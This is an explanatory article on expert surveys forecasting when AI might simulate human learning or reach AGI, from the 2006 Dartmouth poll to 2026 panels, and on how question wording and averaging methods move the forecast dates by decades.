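# Why some experts expect AI to simulate human learning only decades from now, or never

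## The 2006 Dartmouth poll and the question it asked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do what people do by thinking. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about when, or whether, machines will match the human mind. In 2026 experts' forecasts, known in the field as timelines, still range from a year or two to many decades, and some experts answer "never". Learning is one of the main points of disagreement. People pick up new skills from little experience and keep them. Simulating human learning means reproducing that ability in a machine, whether or not the machine works like a brain.

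An often-quoted piece of evidence for the long view is an audience poll from AI@50, a three-day conference that Dartmouth College held in July 2006 to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that launched the field. On the first day, the organisers asked the audience a dozen multiple-choice questions, to be answered on wireless handsets. One question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of those who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

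For years the poll circulated as little more than that pair of percentages. AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI, wrote in its *AI@50 Survey* (2014) that it did not know how many people had voted, and that the original web record had gone offline. The figures do survive. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, printed three of the questions with every answer option, having obtained the results from the organisers. Two of the three offered the same five options:

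| Answer | Simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | Understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 12 (11%) |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 (2%) | 15 (14%) |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 (11%) | 24 (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 15 (14%) |
| Total | 123 | 110 |

So 23 people out of 123, about 19%, thought machines might simulate all of human intelligence by 2056. In the right-hand column, "never" got 15 votes, compared with 50 in the left, although only 13 fewer people voted. If nobody new joined in between, at least 22 of the people who had ruled out full simulation gave a date for understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought. Some of them may have felt that the brain's architecture is only part of what we would need to know. Still, the word "every" seems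 to explain a fair share of the 50 "never" votes.

It is harder to establish who the 123 respondents were. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) call them a "handpicked group of academic AI researchers" in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*. Luke Muehlhauser says that many were college students in *When Will AI Be Created?*, an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The printed programme from Dartmouth College (2006) suggests something in between. In it, the organisers thank DARPA, the US military's research agency, for money to invite twenty-five young postdoctoral researchers. The programme also lists about forty speakers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Even if every speaker voted, about eighty votes came from other attendees. The published figures don't separate the two groups, so we can't tell whether the speakers were more or less hopeful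 than their audience.

### The conjecture behind the question

The organisers took their wording from the field's founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It asked for a two-month study by ten people, starting from the conjecture that researchers could, in principle, describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" exactly enough for someone to build a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs, rather than the speed or memory of computers.

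The conjecture is about what is possible in principle and gives no date, so one could accept it and still expect to wait a thousand years. In 2006 the organisers turned it into a question about when, and kept the demanding requirement that machines simulate learning as well as every other aspect of intelligence. Later accounts mostly quote a shorter version, "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?", which doesn't mention learning.

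The Dartmouth test is a much higher bar than doing most paid work. A machine fails it by falling short on a single faculty, but software can do an employer's tax returns without being able to learn unrelated skills. Jobs do require learning, but a developer can supply much of it from outside by retraining the system when the work changes, whereas the Dartmouth wording requires the machine itself to have the ability. One of the AI specialists whom Goertzel and colleagues questioned in 2009 also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine capable of powerful and creative thinking than one that imitates the many behaviours of a human mind, such as getting bored and distracted. On that view, machines might do Nobel-quality science while "every aspect" remained out of reach, partly because nobody would see a reason to pay for the rest.

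Muehlhauser suspected that some voters had counted consciousness as an aspect of intelligence and answered "never" on philosophical grounds, and that far fewer would have done so if asked about replacing humans in almost all jobs. A later survey gives this some support. Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people when machines able to carry out most human professions would become as likely as not to exist, and only 4% answered "never", though the respondents were different and the question was structured differently. At least one Dartmouth voter tied human-likeness to consciousness. Vincent Müller took part in the poll, though his vote is not on record. In his conference paper, published as Müller (2007), *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, he argued that robots without any central control might become full-blown intelligent agents, but would not be conscious and so would not be human-like.

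Others around the conference used similarly broad definitions. John McCarthy, the lead organiser of the 1956 workshop, used "human-level AI" to mean machines that really have a mind, according to the newspaper report *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006). Brock Brower of the 2006 steering committee told the same reporter that at 75 you begin to think of your emotions as part of your intelligence. These examples show that the question left the fifty "never" voters free to have consciousness or feelings in mind, but not how many did.

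### What the speakers expected

Five veterans of the 1956 workshop came to AI@50, and the organisers asked them what AI would be like in another fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI likely by 2056 but not assured, which made him more optimistic than four fifths of those present. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, said that really smart machines were not that far off and that the danger lay in politics, because such technology puts great power in the hands of individuals and governments. Oliver Selfridge expected that by 2056 computers would do more planning and even incorporate feelings, but would still fall short of human level. Trenchard More considered it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination. Marvin Minsky gave no date, but said that progress needed a few bright researchers pursuing their own ideas and complained that too few students were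 doing so.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest forecast. He said one could be confident that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, by about 2031. In this test a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Many in the audience disagreed. Kurzweil gave a talk with almost the same title elsewhere that week, and Chao and Aggarwal (2006) took notes on his reasoning in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. He said that the power of information technology was doubling every year, and so was the resolution at which scientists could model the brain. He argued that because the human genome contains at most about 100 million bytes of compressed code, the brain's basic design must be far simpler than the finished organ, and engineers could hope to copy it. He answered the objection that exponential trends cannot go on forever by saying that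 there are limits, but not very limiting ones.

Much of that argument concerns the supply of computing power and brain data. The 1955 proposal had already identified the step from there to a working account of thought as the hard part, and McCarthy still thought so in 2006. He told Bradbury that AI had turned out "a lot harder to develop than was anticipated" and that humans were not very good at understanding intelligence. The conference director, the philosopher James Moor, gave an example in *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth. A machine told that something is a stairway has the label, but it does not think about going up or down. People gather such background knowledge over a lifetime and take it for granted.

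### Three claims inside "decades, if ever"

Anyone who says that machines will simulate human learning in decades, if ever, could mean one of three things, and the poll results don't show which.

The most sweeping claim is that it is impossible for AI to simulate human learning. More's remark about imagination comes close to this claim. Slow progress alone could not establish it, because slow progress can still eventually succeed. Establishing it would require an argument about what machines or minds are.

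A person can also think that simulating human learning is possible but far off. In a 2009 conversation that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he could find no reason in principle why machines smarter than people could not eventually exist, and he thought a few thousand years was a reasonable estimate. At Dartmouth he would have had to choose the same answer as someone expecting success in 2060. The relevant evidence for this view concerns rates of progress and how much remains to be done.

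The remaining claim is that present methods will not lead to AI that can simulate human learning. Müller argues this about one method, robots without central control. The claim doesn't imply a date, since a better method might be found next year or in a century. It also becomes outdated quickly, because it depends on the methods in use, which have changed a great deal since 2006. Speakers at AI@50 were still debating whether to base AI on logic or probability, and neural networks were one approach among several.

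Those networks, which the 1955 proposal calls "neuron nets", now underlie nearly all the leading systems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers begin by running vast amounts of text through it. At each point the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with what follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Over trillions of repetitions the network comes to produce fluent prose and store a great deal of knowledge. Developers later train it on examples of good answers and on tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. The network makes many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever tended to score well.

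After training, the developers normally fix the weights and release the system, and all its users work with copies of the same network. Given a manual, or three examples of an unfamiliar pattern, the system can often apply them straight away, because it computes each new word from all the text in front of it. This doesn't change the weights. A product may save notes and feed them back as text the next day, and the developers may later train a new version on what users did, but the network itself does not ordinarily change through its work as a new employee does over the first month in a job. Forecasters disagree in large part about whether this is a deep limitation or a detail that engineers can work around.

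### Forecasts as probabilities

The Dartmouth voters could choose a span of years but not say how sure they were. Someone who saw a 40% chance of success by 2056 and someone who saw almost none would both reasonably have answered "more than 50 years". The organisers also asked for the earliest that machines would succeed, which a careful voter might have taken as a request for the most optimistic date worth considering, and others as a request for a best guess. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) raises the same doubt about every poll that asks only for a date, because the answers may not mean the year by which the event is as likely as not.

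A probability forecast avoids this by attaching chances to dates. A forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The year at 50% is that person's median forecast. For a group, the median is usually the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from soonest to latest. With 123 votes at Dartmouth, the middle one is the 62nd, which falls under "more than 50 years". A few extreme answers hardly move the median. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 3000, the median is 2040, while the ordinary average is 2233.

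A median date leaves room for an earlier arrival, which readers can easily miss. The forecaster in the example, whose median is 2050, can fairly be described as expecting human-level AI to take decades, but also gives it a one in ten chance of arriving by 2030.

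## What surveys of experts have found since 1973

In 1973, decades before the audience poll at AI@50, the British machine intelligence pioneer Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level, and offered answers from five years to more than fifty. Almost nobody chose five or ten years. The others were divided between twenty years, fifty, and more than fifty, so experts already disagreed by decades when the field was seventeen years old.

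In 2009, Goertzel and his colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. The researchers asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing a third-grade pupil's schoolwork, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human ability. Most respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades, as might be expected of people who had chosen to work on it. But they disagreed sharply about the timing, and even about the order of the milestones.

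Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 shows how much forecasts can depend on who is asked. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to carry out most human professions by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. But 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended AGI conferences, a group in which 65% of those invited replied. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited AI authors replied, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2050, compared with 2040 for the AGI group.

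In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published the year before at two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of those invited responded, 352 people in all. They were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population in 2019, using a slightly easier target, and got 2060. Grace's team repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 and also got 2060. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published that result in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), together with a much larger survey from October 2023.

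| Year | Who answered | Target | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 67 computer scientists (Michie) | Adult human-level intelligence | Split between 20, 50 and more than 50 years |
| 2009 | 21 people at the AGI-09 conference | Four milestones, from schoolwork to superhuman ability | Mostly within the coming decades |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (Müller and Bostrom) | Most human professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 to 2050 |
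| 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 machine learning authors (Zhang and colleagues) | Almost every human task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 machine learning authors | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | HLMI | 2047 |

These researchers' answers don't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. The date they expected hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 38 because time passed. After 2022, the date itself moved much earlier.

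### The 2023 survey

The 2023 round appears to be the largest survey to ask AI researchers for dates. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them, a little over 20,000 people. In a pilot, it offered payment to about a thousand of them and nothing to another thousand. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. Each participant saw only some of the questions, so the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is based on answers from 1,714 people.

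Those respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average showed a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Fourteen months earlier, those years had been 2029 and 2060.

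The date by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came thirteen years closer in little more than a year, after moving by one year in the previous six. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to everyone else, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change. A separate 774 people answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which it becomes possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined date was 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. The gap of almost seventy years between the HLMI and FAOL dates may come more from the wording of the questions than from what respondents believe.

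It is hard to know how much weight to give the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI forecast. ChatGPT gave researchers good reason to revise their forecasts. But the team had also asked in both years about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, and these came only one year closer on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later. A task already expected within a decade can't move thirteen years closer. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their long-term forecasts much more than their short-term ones. More oddly still, 15 of the 18 milestones that the team had asked about in 2016 had moved later by 2023, while HLMI had moved earlier.

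For all but six of the 39 tasks on the 2023 list, the respondents saw at least even odds that AI could do them within ten years. One of the tasks they expected in that time was beating human novices at half of a set of Atari video games after only twenty minutes of play, which tests sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. So the researchers who put HLMI at 2047 expected AI to learn quickly from little practice before then, at least in video games.

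They were also fairly calm about what would follow. Assuming HLMI arrives, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. But about half of those asked gave at least a 50% chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The two answers are hard to reconcile, though they came from different people.

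The article came out in a journal in October 2025, but its figures, including the 2047 estimate that still circulates, show what researchers thought in October 2023. By January 2026, the AI Impacts blog had added a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and replies to questions about the method, but no newer round of the survey.

### Two surveys without a date

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Its president, Francesca Rossi, had convened 24 experienced researchers to write it, including Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The society also polled the wider AI community. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). In the poll's best-known result, 76% of respondents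 thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" (building the same kinds of system with more data and computing power) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

The question covered current approaches of every kind, but journalists and others have read the result as a verdict on language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots. The news site The Decoder, for example, ran it under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The answer also concerns methods and gives no date, so the 76% may include people who expect AGI by 2030 as well as people who think it impossible. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so "current" means the approaches of about that time.

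Answers to the AAAI's questions on reasoning suggest what many of the doubters thought was missing. About 62% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic instead of learned weights. But only about 55% of the survey's respondents answered these questions, and 79% of those said that the topic was relevant to their own research. Specialists in logic may know best what learned systems lack, but they may also be especially reluctant to believe that machines can do without logic.

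In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London asked researchers whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable. The team emailed almost 100,000 people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to an online repository, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team deliberately left AGI undefined, so respondents were not all answering the same question. The 24% also differ from the "never" voters at Dartmouth, because a person can think AGI is possible but not inevitable, given that governments might forbid it or investors might lose patience. Among those who rejected inevitability, 10% named hype as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who accepted it.

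### The 2026 panel

The newest predicted dates from a large group of experts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in the summer of 2025. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that track what experts, the general public and "superforecasters" believe about AI. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

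"Expert" has a broad meaning here. The report on LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. That is a reasonable mix for questions about jobs and growth, but when the question is whether machines can learn as people do, many of the answers come from people who follow the technology without building it.

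The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported it in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI must be on the market and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

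The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Asked when it would arrive if it did so by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. These years assume that AGI arrives this century, so the median expert's overall chance reaches 50% somewhat later than 2050.

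This definition excludes physical work such as laying bricks, cutting hair and the manual side of surgery. A panellist could expect AGI in 2050 and still think that machines able to do everything people do are much further off. HLMI includes every task, physical ones too, so one would expect it to come later than the panel's AGI. Yet the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 put HLMI at 2047, three years before the panel's date for AGI, and they had not seen the progress of 2024 and 2025. The make-up of the panel may explain part of this difference, and the rule that a majority must agree may explain some of it too, since people could dispute whether AGI had arrived for years after the first of them were convinced.

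The panel's forecasts of AI's impact are rising slowly. In the first wave, in 2025, the institute asked the panel to rank AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

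Experts in the same wave of the survey also made a short-range forecast about software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that the best AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected by December had come within three weeks. Believers in short timelines would predict that progress would be faster than the experts expected, but this result is not enough to conclude that the 2050 forecast for AGI is equally far off, because software tasks are only a small part of what the AGI question covers.

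The institute's next two survey waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers harms, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits.

### Who answers, and what they have at stake

Other groups expect AGI much sooner than the LEAP panel does. In February 2026, 59 people answered a questionnaire before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including many manual ones. One respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if only computer jobs counted. The latest year anyone gave was 2045, which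 is still earlier than the LEAP panel's median.

Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, polled people who work on national security, and most expected AGI-like systems within a few years (*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

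In the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading firms "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing it. Shengjia Zhao, one of the signatories, added that the leading laboratories were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence. The petition doesn't show what the typical employee thinks, because it gave no probabilities and employees who disagreed had no way to record their view. A wish for restraint also doesn't imply a forecast, and it isn't confined to company staff. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier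 development.

Roughly, the more a group's work presupposes powerful AI, the sooner its members expect it. Knowledge could explain this, because company staff see systems before the public does and safety specialists think full-time about where the technology is going. But self-selection would produce the same pattern even if neither group had special knowledge. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to find AI safety urgent, and so less likely to become leaders in it. Those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would not be at such a summit. The organisers agreed that their sample was self-selected. The middle half of the 59 answers fell between 2031 and 2036, a narrow range that is also consistent with self-selection.

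AI researchers as a whole are also self-selected, since few people spend a career on a problem they consider hopeless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of them may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can do. In all three of the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, so a different mix of countries would also have changed the overall result.

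In the 2023 survey, 85% of the people contacted did not reply, and in O'Donovan's more than 90% did not. At least in 2023, this seems to have caused only limited bias. Grace's team kept hints about the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting mostly enthusiasts and alarmists, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The clearest exception was researchers with more than a thousand citations, who were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average. Only 7.6% of the respondents said that they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people with a strong interest in the question, but it also means that the most widely quoted date in the field is largely the opinion of people who had not given the matter much thought.

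Critics have also looked at who runs and funds the surveys. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risks from AI, funded the AI Impacts surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, criticises how the 2023 questionnaire worded its questions about human extinction. These objections apply more to the extinction figures than to the HLMI date, since the request for years and probabilities doesn't mention danger.

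People on all sides of this debate have something at stake. Company employees often own shares whose value depends on success, and a safety organisation finds it easier to raise money if AGI is near. Academics who have spent decades on other methods have reason to hope that scaling will fail. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake, and argue that those closest to a technology are usually the least certain about it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are among those closest to AI, but they don't sound especially uncertain. Still, company researchers can be wary of hype. In O'Donovan's survey, 7% of the respondents from firms named it as their main worry, compared with 4% of the others.

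Superforecasters are perhaps the closest to a disinterested group, because the institute chose them for their past accuracy rather than any connection with AI. Their median of 2047 is only three years earlier than the LEAP experts', which makes it harder to dismiss long timelines as the bias of one profession. But they have shown their skill on questions that are resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has yet had the chance to show it on a question like this one.

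## Why wording and averaging move the answers by decades

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task (HLMI) by 2047 and every occupation (FAOL) by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that could do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, could do the surgeon's job, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after it. The gap was 69 years in 2023, and it was larger in earlier surveys, at more than 70 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

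Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to some differences between the questions. One is that they told only the people asked about HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expected a world war or an economic collapse might have given a later date for FAOL. This probably explains little of the gap. Adamczewski (2024) reran the original analysis in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the average probability of FAOL reached 20% in 2051, when the average for HLMI was above 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to see a roughly 60% chance of a disaster within 28 years big enough to hold up automation.

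The order of the questions may matter more. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for automating four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the most popular category, with 91 suggestions, followed by the sciences with 77. So they answered the FAOL question with a very hard job in mind, often one close to their own work. The HLMI group had no such prompt, and their date looks too early beside other answers in the same survey. Respondents gave later even-odds dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers, and for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, than for HLMI, although "every task" includes all of that work.

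Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace their staff rather than when machines could do the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labour (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, even though the instructions for both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". Researchers hurrying through the questionnaire could have misread the question in the same way. But the same review notes that American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into large gains in productivity, and even a four-decade delay would account for little more than half of the gap.

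The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was already present in the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Grace's team also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and projected that rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, close to the aggregate forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, since the typical respondent had worked in the area for only five years, and one area can reach human level long before the rest.

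The wording and the warm-up questions are therefore the most likely causes, which suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable, which is different from saying that experts disagree.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace's team also varied the form of the question. A random half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a definite forecast should give the same curve either way. But the group that named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while the group that gave probabilities reached it after 34, in 2057. The well-known 2047 estimate comes from combining the two.

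The raw answers differ just as much. The median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 20 years, but the median respondent asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years said 30%. For retail salespeople, the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043, but about 85% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

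Grace and colleagues also found in 2016 and 2022 that asking for probabilities produces later dates than asking for years. Perhaps people hesitate to put a high probability on something unprecedented but not to name a year for it. Nobody can say which form of the question comes closer to what respondents believe. Comparisons over time are more reliable. Even the 34-year figure from 2023 was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so the question's form does not explain the move towards earlier dates.

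The form of the question also affects how many people answer "never". The 2023 survey didn't offer that option, but some respondents typed it in, and the team recorded it as 100 million years. Among the people asked when FAOL would reach a 90% chance, the average answer was about a million years, so at most about one in a hundred can have written "never". At Dartmouth in 2006, "never" was one of five options, and 41% chose it. That question had a different target and was asked seventeen years earlier, so the difference can't be due to format alone. Some people in 2023 still had strong doubts. Of those asked for probabilities, at least 15% gave FAOL no chance within fifty years.

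### How a survey date is made

The 2047 date in the 2023 survey comes from curves that respondents neither drew nor saw. Each person typed in three numbers, which gave three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team then fitted a gamma curve to the points. This standard curve climbs from zero towards 100%, and two numbers define it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches. The software chose the two numbers that minimized the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

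A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always fit three points well. Adamczewski cites a respondent who gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years. The fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the combined result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

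The next step makes much more difference. To combine the curves, the team took the average of everyone's probabilities for each year, and the survey's date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. One could instead take the median probability for each year. Suppose that three people make these forecasts:

| Forecaster | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 99% |
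| Moderate | 50% | 75% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 15% |
| Median of the three | 50% | 75% |
| Average of the three | 48% | 63% |

The two methods give nearly the same result for 2050. But the group's 75% date is 2100 with medians and some time after 2100 with averages. How long after depends on the sceptic. For the average to reach 75%, the three probabilities must add up to 225%, and the optimist and the moderate can contribute at most 200%, so the sceptic must reach at least 25%. If the sceptic never goes above 20%, the average never reaches 75%, even if the other two become certain.

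The optimist has a similar influence in the early years. If the three gave 45%, 10% and 0% for 2035, the average would be 18% and the median 10%. Averaging a group's forecasts therefore tends to give a higher chance of both an early arrival and a very late one than taking the median does. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations.

Neither method is simply correct. Averaging makes sense if you think one of the three forecasters is right and you have no idea which. Taking the median protects the result from a few wild answers, but it also discards information. The sceptic could move from 15% to 70% for 2100 without changing the group's figure at all. Averaging is insensitive to changes in forecasts near 0% or 100%. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the average of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%, although the more doubtful forecaster has become ten times more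 doubtful. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%, so the doubter's forecast has more influence. This method fails on the survey data, however, because many individual curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such forecast forces the group's figure to the same value.

### The same answers, 26 years later

Adamczewski used medians and the more flexible curves. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers the two questions to be about essentially the same event. The table compares his results with his rerun of the original method, which gave a 50% date for FAOL of 2110 instead of the published 2116.

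| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, with medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A minority of sceptics can push an average far into the future, as the year 2843 shows. Using medians stops them from pulling the group's date later. This is why the pooled 80% date is slightly earlier than the one for HLMI alone, even though the pool includes all the later FAOL answers.

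Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that using medians is, so 2073 shouldn't be treated as the corrected date. If the warm-up questions pushed the FAOL answers too late, the pooled date includes that error. His case for pooling is partly practical, because readers mostly see the earlier HLMI date. Of twenty articles he checked that cite the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

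His more useful change is to show how widely individual forecasts vary. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%. On FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers bunch near zero and near certainty, so almost nobody gave a forecast close to the average of about 50%. AI Impacts plans to use his code for later surveys, so anyone comparing a new date with 2047 will need to check that the same method produced both.

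### What counts as AGI

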